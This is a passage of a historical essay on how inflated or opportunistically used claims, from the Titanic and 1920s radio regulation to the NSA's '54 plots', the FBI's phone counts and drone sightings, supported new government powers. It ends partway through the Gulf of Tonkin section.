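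More people probably died because the liner Californian, which was closer to the Titanic than the Carpathia was, had only one radio operator and he had gone to bed. Amateurs had nothing to do with that failure. The American and British inquiries both called for a continuous radio watch at sea, and Congress required one on larger passenger ships that July. The Senate committee also asked for a law against amateur interference, although its own findings gave little reason to think that interference had made the disaster worse.

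The Radio Act followed on 13 August. The Act, reprinted in *Radio Laws of the U S* (1931), required a licence for any transmission that crossed a state line or interfered with one that did. It barred private stations from wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, which left that range to the government. Amateurs had to stay at or below 200 metres and one kilowatt unless the secretary of commerce made an exception. Engineers of the time thought such short waves were nearly useless over long distances. The Act also made sending a false distress call a crime.

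The Navy therefore got most of what it had wanted before the Titanic sailed. The results for the Marconi company were mixed. It had long refused to exchange messages with ships that used rival equipment, and had opposed the Berlin radio convention of 1906 for requiring such exchanges. The Act brought American law into line with that convention. But the company also gained, because ships needed more operators to keep a continuous watch and fewer amateurs meant less interference with its paid messages.

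The Senate had approved the Berlin convention on 3 April, twelve days before the Titanic sank, so some form of licensing was coming anyway. The disaster drew attention to an old complaint about the amateurs. Moving them to 200 metres answered that complaint but would not have saved anyone on the ship, so that part of the Act looks like opportunistic use of a real disaster, helped by unproven accusations.

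### The telephones in wartime

The 1912 Act also let the president close or take over any radio station in time of war, "public peril or disaster". Woodrow Wilson did so on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War. No such law covered telephones, and the country had been at war for fifteen months when the government took them over.

Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had wanted public ownership of the telephone and telegraph systems since 1913. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) follows his campaign through the official papers. In his annual report of December 1913, he disclosed that the Post Office had been studying whether to acquire them. The next month he sent the Senate nearly 150 pages in favour of public ownership. Wilson was unenthusiastic and the press was largely hostile, but Burleson repeated the request in his annual reports. In January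 1918 Representative James Aswell introduced a bill for permanent government operation of the telephones, but it never got out of committee.

Aswell introduced another bill in June, this one limited to the duration of the war, and Burleson now made a military argument for it. He wrote to the chairman of the House committee that control was needed "to prevent communications by spies and other public enemies", and warned that a large part of the system might be paralysed. The House committee heard only Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy, all known supporters of public ownership. Newcomb Carlton, president of Western Union, told a Senate committee that he saw no need to take the telegraphs and even less need to take the telephones. Carlton was not neutral, but even the bill's supporters in the House described it as a precaution in case an emergency arose.

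The most likely emergency was a strike by Western Union's telegraphers, who had called one for 8 July but put it off at the request of the secretary of labor. Wilson had promised to use the power only if the telegraph workers struck. He signed the resolution on 16 July and took over the telephones and telegraphs by proclamation six days later, with no strike under way. Galbi (2010), in *Government Takeover of All Telephone Systems*, notes that the railways, already run by the government, depended heavily on the telegraph, but finds that neither this nor any other specific wartime need clearly justified taking over every telephone system.

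The timing of the cable seizure is even harder to explain by the war. Wilson's proclamation on the undersea cables is dated 2 November 1918. The fighting stopped on 11 November, and Burleson ordered the takeover on the 18th. In December he was still citing the "present emergency" as a reason to put two competing cable systems under one management. When the Commercial Cable Company resisted, he denied its officers and directors any say in running it. He also argued that competing networks were wasteful and that the country needed a single one, a peacetime reason he seems to have believed throughout.

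The Navy's allies in Congress acted just as quickly, introducing a bill on 21 November, ten days after the armistice, to give the Navy permanent control of radio. The chairman of the responsible House committee had introduced a bill for naval control in 1916, before the country was at war. The new bill failed, partly because congressmen were angry to learn that the Navy had been buying up radio companies.

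AT&T benefited from Burleson's year in charge. The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so the company's managers stayed on. The government also guaranteed AT&T's dividend. Burleson pressed competing telephone companies to merge and approved 34 consolidations. He introduced installation charges of up to $15, raised long-distance rates by 20 percent and then raised local rates. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, had earlier worried that he would no longer be able to raise capital, but Carlton told him that the takeover was "your salvation" because the government would be able to increase his rates.

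Those increases destroyed the case for public ownership, which had rested on the promise of cheaper service. Regulators in ten states won injunctions against some of the increases. The Supreme Court sided with Burleson in June 1919, ruling that Congress's war power overrode state control of rates, but by then consumers, state officials and the unions had lost patience with government control. The government returned the wires at midnight on 31 July 1919, having paid the companies about $13 million to cover the shortfall.

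Under Congress's resolution, Post Office control was to end when a peace treaty was ratified, but that clause did not end the takeover. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not make a separate peace with Germany until 1921, so the clause alone would have left the Post Office in charge for about two more years.

Burleson's motive is easier to establish than most because he had published it. The war and the threatened strike were real, but he used both opportunistically to get control he had been requesting for years on other grounds. He also exaggerated the military need somewhat.

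### The radio disorder of 1926

After the Navy failed, radio returned to private hands under the 1912 Act, which Congress had written for ships and telegraph messages. Public broadcasting began around 1920. Hoover became secretary of commerce in March 1921, and by July 1922 his department had issued more than 450 broadcasting licences, nearly all of them since the previous November. He held four national conferences between 1922 and 1925. By his own account, the broadcasters agreed to treat him as an umpire regardless of their legal rights.

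In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio* (1923), a federal appeals court held that Hoover could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant. For three years he worked on the basis that he could still choose the wavelength, which is also how the Supreme Court later read the decision.

The Zenith Radio Corporation of Chicago upset the arrangement. Its licence let it broadcast for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith began transmitting at other times and on 329.5 metres, a wavelength that the United States had agreed to leave to Canada. The government prosecuted, but on 16 April 1926, in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge Wilkerson found for the company. He reasoned that Congress had written the regulations into the Act itself and had "withheld" from the secretary any power to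 add to them. He also held that if the Act did let Hoover divide hours between Zenith and General Electric, it should have set a standard for doing so, which it had not.

One court had suggested that Hoover could assign wavelengths, but another had acquitted a station that ignored its assignment, so his department asked the attorney general which was right. *A request for decision on radio law* (1926), a notice in an electrical engineers' journal, explained that Congress had failed to finish a radio law and that the courts had left the matter confused. It called the right to assign and enforce wavelengths "the key to the whole regulation". On 8 July William Donovan, the acting attorney general, answered that the secretary could not assign channels, set hours, limit power or issue licences for a limited period. The next day, Hoover stopped trying to enforce his assignments.

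Stations began to move, and almost 200 new ones went on the air between July 1926 and the following February, by the Supreme Court's later count. The best measurements come from the first annual report (1927) of the Federal Radio Commission, the agency Congress created to deal with the disorder. The commission found 732 stations sharing 89 wavelengths. Forty-one of the stations were on or overlapping the six channels reserved for Canada. Another count found 129 stations operating between the authorised channels, which were 10 kilocycles apart. Each of these interfered with reception on its own frequency and on the regular channels above and below it.

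Some broadcasters went to court instead of changing channels. The *Chicago Tribune*, which owned a station, sued a newer one, Oak Leaves, that had moved close to its wavelength. According to Quimbee's summary of *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, the *Tribune* argued that it had long used the wavelength, had spent heavily on the station, and had listeners who knew where to find it. In November 1926 an Illinois state court ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilocycles away. A *Chicago Daily News* story, reproduced in slides for a talk on Hazlett's work, *The Political Spectrum* (2015), reported that for the first time a court had declared "that property rights may be created in the air". By February, *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927), in the magazine *Radio Broadcast*, reported that several courts had upheld or were about to uphold the claims of whoever had used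 a wavelength first.

Congress rejected private ownership of wavelengths. A joint resolution of 8 December 1926 required licence applicants to sign away any claim to own one. The Radio Act of 23 February 1927 provided for the use of channels, "but not the ownership thereof", under licences for limited periods. The new commission would grant licences where they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

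### Did Hoover let it happen?

Hazlett made his case in a 1990 article, which *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) summarises before disputing it. Earlier economists, following Ronald Coase, had treated the 1927 Act as an honest mistake by legislators who had not realised that property rights could prevent interference. Hazlett replied that legislators did know this, because the Oak Leaves court had just shown them. He argued that the Act gave Congress and the regulators influence over broadcasters and protected established broadcasters from newcomers, and that chaos was "strategically introduced into the political process" to bring this bargain about. In a passage from his 2017 book, quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Hazlett's Political Spectrum*, he writes that the chaos lasted only from 9 July 1926 to 23 February 1927 and concludes that Hoover "created a problem in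 order to solve it".

Hoover certainly wanted a statute. In 1923 he published *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*, which called the situation "simply intolerable", and a review of Hazlett's book from the Hoover Institution quotes him that year as wanting the government to decide "who shall use the traffic channels and under what conditions". The review also emphasizes a remark in his memoirs that the success of the voluntary system had been an obstacle to legislation. He told the same story in *Radio Gets A Policeman*, a recollection from the 1950s. He said members of congressional committees kept asking why he was bothering them when things were working, until a Chicago station broke away and won in court and "Congress woke up". He did not mention his own decision to stop enforcement.

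Hoover made this suggestive remark some thirty years later, while explaining why Congress had been slow. He could have noticed that a crisis helped without having wanted one. His memory was also unreliable on the point at issue. In the same recollection, he said that until 1924 he had thought it too early to draft legislation, which is hard to reconcile with a 1923 article about the urgent need for it.

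Hoover's failure to appeal the Zenith ruling, which Hazlett's supporters also stress, may be weaker evidence than it seems. Zenith was a criminal prosecution that ended in a finding for the defendants on agreed facts, and American prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal. Hoover could still have brought a fresh case in another district, relied on the 1923 decision, or kept bluffing, since most stations had gone along with him so far. Instead he asked for a formal opinion, which was likely to give him an answer he could not ignore. But a careful official would also ask for one after losing in court, and once Donovan had replied, further enforcement would have meant claiming a power that the government's own lawyers said he did not have.

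So the critics are right that Hoover lacked legal power, at least after 8 July, and that the interference was real. The commission's report partly supports each side on the interference. Like Hazlett, it dates the worst confusion to the months after July 1926, and he noted in Reason (2024) that the commission later described 1921 to 1926 as "five years of orderly development". But even without the 200 or so newcomers, there would have been about 530 stations on 89 wavelengths, or six to a channel. They could manage by sharing hours and keeping their distance only as long as nearly everyone obeyed Hoover, whose authority was doubtful. The evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson didn't obey him. Her Los Angeles station kept changing wavelength until an inspector sealed it, and she telegraphed Hoover to call off his "minions of Satan".

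Another difficulty for Hazlett is that Congress was already working on radio legislation. President Coolidge told reporters on 27 April 1926 that the House had passed a radio bill and a Senate committee had reported another. This was eleven days after the Zenith ruling and more than two months before enforcement ended. The economist Charlotte Twight argued that Oak Leaves could not have been pivotal, since Congress had begun work months earlier. Hazlett (1998), in *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act*, answered that the case had helped to steer Congress towards public-interest licensing, and that Twight's evidence supported him. The historian Hugh Aitken thought a single state court decision was thin support for a theory, but that people had noticed this one. Both sides can be partly right. Congress had begun work, but the two chambers still disagreed about who should regulate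 radio, and disorder probably made them act sooner.

Moss and Fein explain the rejection of property rights differently. They find that legislators repeatedly worried that a few owners would buy up the airwaves and control what Americans heard. In January 1926, three months before the Zenith ruling and ten months before Oak Leaves, Senator Robert Howell proposed a bill to force any claims to own wavelengths into the open. Representative Luther Johnson, who made the argument most fully, told the House that if a trust bought every newspaper, somebody could start another, but the number of stations was limited, so the public would be helpless if a trust bought them all. Moss and Fein accept that regulation favoured commercial broadcasters and that self-interest may have played a part. They conclude only that the legislators' stated reasons were coherent, and that "we may never be certain" of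 the true ones. Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, goes further and calls the superiority of property rights a myth that depends on ignoring the constraints decision-makers faced.

Hoover also did not get all the power he would have wanted if he had been scheming to control radio. Coolidge wanted radio kept within an existing department because an independent commission would be "responsible to nobody", but Congress created one anyway. The commission's licensing powers were supposed to pass to Hoover's department after a year, but Congress kept extending them until it made them permanent.

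The documents do not establish Hoover's intent. They show that he wanted the law, that he gave up enforcement when told he had no authority, and that he later saw how order had worked against him. Calling the disorder a manufactured crisis would require evidence that he allowed it *in order to* get the law, and his conduct in July 1926 is consistent with either scheming or following legal advice. Harold Brown's stolen letters established who had been helping him. Hazlett's argument has no comparable evidence, such as a note from Hoover to a broadcaster or to Donovan that spring saying what he hoped would follow. Without it, opportunistic use is the safer description, and even that depends on whether the Act went further than the interference required.

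The Act probably gave officials more power than the disorder required, whatever the motives behind it. Much of the commission's early work needed only the power to assign wavelengths. It cleared the Canadian channels, and it expected temporary permits to bring all 129 stray stations back onto the regular scale within about ten days. But the Act also told it to judge which stations deserved to be heard. Henry Bellows, one of the first commissioners, told the League of Women Voters in April 1927 that this amounted to "a censorship of the most extraordinary kind", since the commission would have to rank opera against religious services and jazz against lectures on the diseases of hogs. There were more stations than channels, so some had to be turned away, and the courts' rule of first come, first served would also have caused injustices. Congress chose the rule that gave officials the most discretion.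 Johnson's fear of monopoly was a serious reason for that choice, but it predated the disorder on the airwaves.

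## How have inflated claims about the internet, phones and drones supported new powers?

In recent disputes over the internet, phones and drones, people often cited wrong numbers or repeated correct ones as if they measured something else. Officials then used those numbers to ask for new powers or to defend ones they already had. Historians of the earlier radio dispute disagree about Hoover, but they agree on how many stations were on the air.

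### Pornography on the internet

Marty Rimm was an undergraduate in electrical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University when he began counting the pornography on computer networks. The *Georgetown Law Journal* published his study in June 1995, and *Time* magazine built a cover story on it. Most people took from the story that 83.5 percent of the pictures online were pornographic. Its author, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, wrote in *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015) that it was by far the worst story he had written in 35 years.

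The figure came from Usenet, thousands of public discussion groups that mostly carried text. People could also post pictures, encoded as long strings of characters, mainly in groups whose names began with "alt.binaries". Rimm classed 17 of these groups as pornographic and 15 as not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, quotes the sentence behind the figure in *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, its hostile review of the affair. The pornographic groups had 4,206 image posts, 83.5 percent of the total.

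So the total was about 5,040 posts, and only about 830 of them were in the other 15 groups. The percentage covers a few dozen groups that existed for sharing pictures. It also depends on how Rimm sorted the groups, because he seems to have counted every picture in a "pornographic" group as pornography.

Most of the study was about "adult" bulletin boards. These were private computers that customers dialled directly by telephone, and most offered no connection to the internet when Rimm collected his data. They charged for pictures and usually asked for proof of age. His team gathered 917,410 short descriptions that the boards' owners had written to advertise their files, and checked about 10,000 actual images.

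*Time* reported the two sets of data in consecutive sentences, writing that the team had "surveyed 917,410 sexually explicit pictures, descriptions, short stories and film clips" and then giving the 83.5 percent figure for Usenet. A reader could easily conclude that somebody had looked at nearly a million pictures on the internet and found most of them pornographic. Elmer-DeWitt told a reporter for AP's *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995) that his draft had contained a sentence distinguishing the bulletin boards from the internet, but that he cut it because it was clunky and he had to lose 50 lines.

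Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa made this mistake on the Senate floor on 26 June, the day the story came out. According to the Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995), he said that 83.5 percent of 900,000 images were pornographic and that "these are all on the Internet". He had taken a percentage from about 5,000 Usenet posts and applied it to 900,000 descriptions from businesses that sold pornography. The true share for those descriptions must have been close to 100 percent, but it doesn't show how much of the internet was pornographic. Grassley also stressed that a university had done the study, not "some religious organization". He was asking for votes for his bill, S. 892, on protecting children from computer pornography.

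Other figures in Rimm's study were much less alarming. Rosenberg (1995), in *Talking Back to Time*, pointed out that pornographic images made up about 3 percent of Usenet messages and Usenet carried 11.5 percent of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives about a third of 1 percent. Rimm objected that picture files are far bigger than text messages. Measured by volume, the groups with pornographic pictures accounted for 22 percent of Usenet, or 2.5 percent of internet traffic. Rosenberg found that argument persuasive but still thought 2.5 percent was modest. Rimm's team had also examined 11,576 websites and found R-rated or X-rated images on nine.

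Critics had warned *Time* before it published. When Elmer-DeWitt called Mike Godwin, the EFF's staff lawyer, in the week of 19 June, Godwin told him the methods looked poor. According to Godwin's *JournoPorn* (1995), he asked to see the study and promised not to leak it. But the magazine had got its exclusive by agreeing that no outsider would read the study first. Elmer-DeWitt later dismissed the objections of Donna Hoffman, a Vanderbilt University professor, partly because she had not read the study. The law journal had not sent it to outside experts either, and the law students who edit such journals had little chance of spotting a statistical problem.

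Once Godwin had a copy of the study, he sent copies to Hoffman and to reporters. Hoffman and Novak (1995) criticized both the study and *Time*'s story in detail in *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws*. Their main point was that findings about selected adult bulletin boards apply only to those boards. They also objected to the claim that trading sexual pictures was among the largest recreational uses of computer networks, because Rimm had counted what people posted to Usenet, not what they traded. Godwin added that a study billed as the first of its kind could not show that tastes were becoming more extreme, since it had nothing earlier to compare with.

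All this took about two weeks. The AP was reporting the dispute by 9 July. A few weeks after its cover story, *Time* ran a follow-up that acknowledged "damaging flaws" in the study but none in its own reporting.

It is harder to tell whether Rimm meant to deceive anyone. In an article reprinted in Computer underground Digest (1995), the journalist Brock Meeks reported on 13 July that Rimm had also written a marketing manual called *The Pornographer's Handbook*. The bulletin-board owners had given him their data because he was helping them sell pictures, and they didn't know he would use it in an academic study. That is good evidence that he misled the owners, but it does not show that he made up any numbers. Godwin came to suspect a political ploy. The EFF's review goes further, asserting without offering evidence that the religious right helped Rimm craft the study.

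An earlier survey of Rimm's had also come before a change in the law. In 1983, as a high-school student in Atlantic City, he published a survey that found 64 percent of the students had gambled in the casinos. The casinos called it flawed, but New Jersey raised its gambling age from 18 to 21, Elmer-DeWitt writes. In 1995, though, the worst distortion came from other people, who wrongly said Rimm's paper had found that 83.5 percent of 900,000 internet images were pornographic.

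The Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over computer networks, was already before Congress when the *Time* story appeared, although the study is sometimes blamed for it. Senator James Exon introduced the measure in February, and the Senate passed it by 84 votes to 16 on 14 June, as the Washington Post's *Senate Moves To Ban On-Line Obscenity* reported. The *Time* story came out twelve days after the vote.

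Elmer-DeWitt writes that Exon had looked inside a folder of Rimm's findings, but he gives no source. Rimm's work may have had some influence, because *Time* had already written about it in November 1994. The study arrived while the House was still considering the question, and Ralph Reed of the Christian Coalition cited it in his campaign for the law. Even so, in August the House voted 420 to 4 for an amendment meant to keep federal regulators away from the internet. President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act in February 1996 as part of a larger telecommunications law, and the Supreme Court struck down its indecency provisions in 1997. Grassley's bill never passed.

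Rimm had more influence at his own university, Carnegie Mellon. In the autumn of 1994 he reportedly told the administration that its computers were carrying pictures a court would probably find obscene, and that the university could no longer plead ignorance. Carnegie Mellon then announced that it was cutting off the sex-related newsgroups and most of the picture groups. Rimm disputed some of the details and told Godwin he had opposed the ban.

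### Fifty-four plots

American intelligence officials used a misleading number in 2013 to defend a power they already had. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed the phone numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not their content. The agency did this on the president's authority alone for more than four years, until a secret court approved it in May 2006 under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

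Section 215 was due to expire, but Congress postponed the date twice while the programme was running. The public could not object because it did not know the programme existed until 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published the first article based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

Within two weeks General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the House Intelligence Committee that surveillance had prevented more than 50 terrorist plots around the world, according to *NSA Chief*, a Defense Department news story (Simeone, 2013). He was more careful in a speech later that month, which the NSA published, citing 54 "cases" in which the programmes had contributed to the agency's understanding and had "in many cases, helped enable the disruption of terrorist plots". Twelve of the 54 were cases of material support for terrorism, such as sending money, rather than plots. Most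 of the 54 had no connection to the United States. The list also covered a separate programme, under Section 702 of another law, that collects the emails and calls of foreigners abroad.

These qualifications soon disappeared. ProPublica's *How the NSA's Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread* found intelligence officials and members of Congress saying that the NSA had thwarted 54 attacks. In October, Senator Patrick Leahy asked Alexander to confirm that the cases "weren't all plots, and they weren't all thwarted", and that only 13 had any link to the United States. emptywheel's *The Scandal of Lying about "Thwarted" "Plots" Started 4 Years Ago* has the transcript, in which Alexander agrees. The Washington Times (2013) reported that he also conceded at the hearing that the telephone database had foiled only one or perhaps two plots.

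An independent agency then examined the evidence, including classified material. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) went through the 12 cases in which telephone records had supposedly helped. The number shrinks at each step:

| What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases on the NSA's list | 54 |
| Disrupted plots | 42 |
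| Cases with a link to the United States | 13 |
| Cases in which bulk telephone records played a part | 12 |
| Unknown suspects whom the records arguably helped to identify | 1 |
| Plots that the records directly helped to discover or disrupt | 0 |

The best-known of the 12 was a plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it saw urgent messages asking how to mix explosives. The FBI traced the messages to Najibullah Zazi, near Denver, and more than 100 agents from its Denver office worked on the case. Zazi gave up the plan after learning that the authorities were watching him. The telephone database produced one new number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about and did not arrest until months later.

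The records arguably helped to find only one suspect, Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him without the records. In 2020, a federal appeals court that had read the classified file said that if officials' public statements had suggested that the database was important to the case, the file did not support them.

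The Board accused no one of lying and found no bad faith in how officials had run the programme. It accepted that an intelligence tool can be useful without ever stopping an attack by itself. In five of the cases, the records had helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts, which saved investigators from chasing false leads. But the Board doubted that this justified collecting nearly everyone's records, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and recommended ending it. Two of the five members opposed ending it before there was a replacement, according to a later report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

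Common Dreams (2015) noted that the programme was still running a year later. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection was unlawful, with Section 215 about to expire again. Congress, this time aware of what it was renewing, passed the USA Freedom Act in June. The act left the records with the telephone companies and required the NSA to get a court's approval to search for particular numbers. The new system cost about $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA shut it down in 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

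The claim about 54 plots therefore gave the NSA no new power, but perhaps let it keep an old one for two more years. The claim may not explain even those two years, since Congress is often slow to act without a deadline.

### Locked phones

The FBI also used a misleading number, but it was seeking a power it had never had. Modern phones encrypt their contents, so even the manufacturer cannot read them without the passcode. The bureau said its investigations were "going dark" and wanted companies to build phones that it could access. Apple and Google replied that criminals and foreign spies would use the same means of access.

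In late 2017 the FBI began saying that it had been unable to open 7,775 phones in the past year. Its director, Christopher Wray, called this "a major public safety issue" in January 2018. The bureau had given a figure of 880 for 2016, so the problem seemed to be growing fast. In May the *Washington Post* revealed that the true number was between 1,000 and 2,000 (Meyer, 2018, *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases*). The bureau blamed "programming errors".

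The FBI had kept its records in three databases and counted some phones more than once. Citing *Forbes*, Pfefferkorn adds in *Why Jimmy Can't Count* that a contractor had failed to remove the duplicates and had also counted encrypted apps and files as devices. Duplicates between the databases are probably not enough to explain the total. If each database listed a phone only once, duplicates could at most have tripled the count, turning 2,000 phones into 6,000. The FBI's figure was about four times the true number if that number was 2,000, and nearly eight times if it was 1,000. Counting apps and files as phones would explain the rest of the error.

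Tests of the method had also failed to catch the mistake. Pfefferkorn suspects that people who wanted a large number did not check it closely, but says there was not enough evidence to tell whether the overcount was a mistake or deliberate. She also blames the inflated count for the bureau's request to Congress for $21.6 million for its work on the problem.

More troubling, Attorney General Jeff Sessions used the old figure in a speech on 7 May 2018, after the FBI had found the error in April. Human Rights Watch (2018) and 20 other groups asked the Justice Department's inspector general to find out why. Nobody had shown that Sessions knew of the error, though the speech was deceitful if he did. If nobody had told him, those who knew were at fault for letting him keep using the figure.

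The inspector general had just finished investigating another FBI claim about a locked phone. After a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, investigators could not open an iPhone that one of them had used. On 16 February 2016 the government asked a court to order Apple to help unlock it, saying the FBI could not get in without the company. Apple resisted. In late March the government withdrew the request because an outside firm had found a way in.

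A senior FBI official had worried that one of the bureau's own units might have been able to open the phone all along, and that it had stayed silent while the director, James Comey, told Congress otherwise. In March 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported finding no evidence of this. The FBI could not open the phone when it went to court or when Comey testified, so what they said was accurate at the time.

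But the bureau had not looked everywhere for a solution before making that claim. The unit that got the solution from the outside firm had a head who was not asked to help before Comey's February testimony and who began looking only on the eve of the court filing. Managers gave conflicting accounts of whether units were supposed to work together. Some officials were frustrated when the solution turned up, because it ended what Human Rights Watch, quoting the inspector general, calls their "poster child" case. Pfefferkorn describes one official's conduct as wilful blindness.

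That would be a serious fault, but it differs from lying about what the FBI could do, and both differ from counting a phone three times. The bureau gained little from either claim. It never got the court precedent it wanted against Apple, and Congress did not require companies to build in access. The underlying problem was real, though, because even 1,000 locked phones kept investigators with warrants from reading a lot of evidence.

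### Drones over airports

The inflated drone numbers have come mostly from the public. At night, a drone looks like a small moving light, as do many other things in the sky. People on the ground cannot easily judge a light's size or distance, and once news coverage has prompted them to watch the sky, they report lights they would normally ignore.

On the evening of 19 December 2018, a security officer at Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, reported seeing drones. The airport closed its runway for most of the next day and a half because each time it prepared to reopen, somebody reported another drone. About 1,000 flights were cancelled or diverted, disrupting the journeys of some 140,000 people just before Christmas. Sussex Police eventually counted 129 separate sightings, including 109 from witnesses they considered credible, many of whom worked at the airport.

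None of those 109 sightings led to a drone or an operator. Police arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them £200,000. Nobody has published an authenticated photograph of the drone. During the investigation, a senior detective said it was possible that there had never been one, but the force then played down the remark. Its chief constable was certain that there had been a drone, but acknowledged that some people might have seen the police's own drones, which were searching for it. Credible witnesses who are honest and used to watching aircraft can still be wrong about a light in the dark.

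The government announced new powers on 7 January 2019, less than three weeks after the airport reopened. In March it widened the no-fly zone around airports from one kilometre to about five. The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets police stop and search people and vehicles for drones used in certain offences, search premises with a warrant, and order someone to land a drone.

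Ministers had promised a drone bill in 2017 and consulted on police powers in the summer of 2018, so Gatwick added urgency to an existing plan rather than prompting it. The powers are also fairly modest, and closing an airport is expensive whether or not there is a drone, so the government had a reasonable case for them without establishing what people saw.

The New Jersey reports, which were far more numerous, began in November 2024 near Picatinny Arsenal, a military research site, and spread across the state and its neighbours. Local politicians speculated that foreign powers were involved, and one congressman said the drones came from an Iranian "mothership" off the coast. The Pentagon said there was no such ship. By mid-December the FBI had received more than 5,000 tips, of which about 100 seemed worth following up.

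On 16 December four federal bodies, including the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, said in a joint statement that they thought people had seen lawful drones flown by companies, hobbyists and police, as well as aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. They had found nothing anomalous and no danger to the public. In the same statement they urged Congress to extend and expand their powers against drones.

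The agencies therefore did not exaggerate the danger, and were trying to calm people down. But they used the public's alarm to ask for a power that, by their own account, the sightings did not justify. They had other reasons for asking. A 2018 law allowed Homeland Security and the Justice Department to seize or disable threatening drones, but it was temporary, and Congress had been renewing it for a few months at a time. State and local police had no such authority. Senator Chuck Schumer tried to get a broader bill through the Senate that week without a vote, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it, objecting to the rush.

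In January 2025 the new White House press secretary said the government had authorised many of the New Jersey drones for research and other purposes. That same month a hobbyist's drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and tore a hole in its wing, which grounded the plane while the city's suburbs were burning. This confirmed collision is better evidence for counter-drone powers than the 5,000 tips about lights.

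Congress granted the wider powers in December 2025 through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence bill. State and local police and prison staff may now take over or disable a drone that poses a credible threat to places such as stadiums, prisons and critical infrastructure, if they have had federal training and use approved equipment. The act also renewed the federal agencies' powers until 2031. When it passed, the United States was about to host the football World Cup, which gave legislators a more pressing reason to act than the New Jersey drone sightings.

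The danger from drones was greater in Europe. About twenty Russian drones flew into Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Copenhagen airport closed for nearly four hours on 22 September after people reported drones there. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the incident the most serious attack on the country's critical infrastructure so far and would not rule out Russian involvement. Reports followed from other Danish airports, and then from Munich, Brussels and elsewhere.

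The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the website Dronewatch reviewed about sixty reported drone incidents across eleven countries that autumn. In most of them they found no firm evidence of a drone, and in a number of them the object turned out to be something else, such as an aeroplane or a star. Drones may still have been present in some of the unconfirmed cases, because a drone can leave no trace and airports often lacked equipment that could have detected one. But Frederiksen had described an attack before anyone had established what was there.

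After Munich airport closed on two nights running at the start of October, Markus Söder, the premier of Bavaria, demanded that police be able to shoot drones down at once. On 8 October the federal cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police do so, and in November it backed another to give the armed forces a larger role. Germany was already working on such laws before the closures. The drones over Poland were a good reason to want them, but the airport reports were a much weaker one, because witnesses had repeatedly mistaken aeroplanes for drones. Police who shoot at a light over a busy airport need to be sure that it is not an aeroplane.

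## How were past exaggerations exposed, and how long did it take?

In 1995, critics discredited Marty Rimm's study of pornography in about two weeks. It took 41 years for the public to learn how intelligence officers had distorted the evidence for a naval attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. Most other exaggerations took somewhere between those two lengths of time to expose. One came to light after a thief emptied Harold Brown's desk, another when a trade association corrected its own figure, and a third when an oversight board used its legal right to read secret files.

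In both the Tonkin affair and California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001, the records needed to expose the exaggeration existed from the start, but the people holding them did not use them for years.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the Maddox. Two nights later the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, picked up what looked like more boats on radar and opened fire. The Turner Joy fired over 300 rounds. Pilots overhead saw no boats, and soon afterwards the officer in command, Captain John Herrick, radioed that the action left "many doubts". President Lyndon Johnson still ordered air strikes within hours. On 7 August Congress passed a resolution that his officials had first drafted in June, authorising him to use armed force to defend South Vietnam and its neighbours.

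Intercepted radio messages overcame the doubts. The NSA had translated one in which a North Vietnamese sender seemed to report on the battle and admit losing two ships. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, treated it as proof.

Decades later, Hanyok, one of the agency's own historians, checked that conclusion in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* by gathering every relevant intercept he could find. The official account rested on 15 published reports. Hanyok assembled 122 and compared what the listening stations had sent in with what headquarters had passed on. Fifty-nine of the 122 concerned the supposed second attack. Of those, the agency's October 1964 chronology used only the six that could suggest North Vietnam meant to attack.

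The other reports undermined the story at almost every point. The first warning came from Marines at Phu Bai in South Vietnam, who intercepted part of an order to some boats and took it for an attack order, although it named no target. A Navy station in the Philippines thought the same message was about refuelling. At almost the same minute that the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that the torpedo boat named in the order was about to be towed for repairs.

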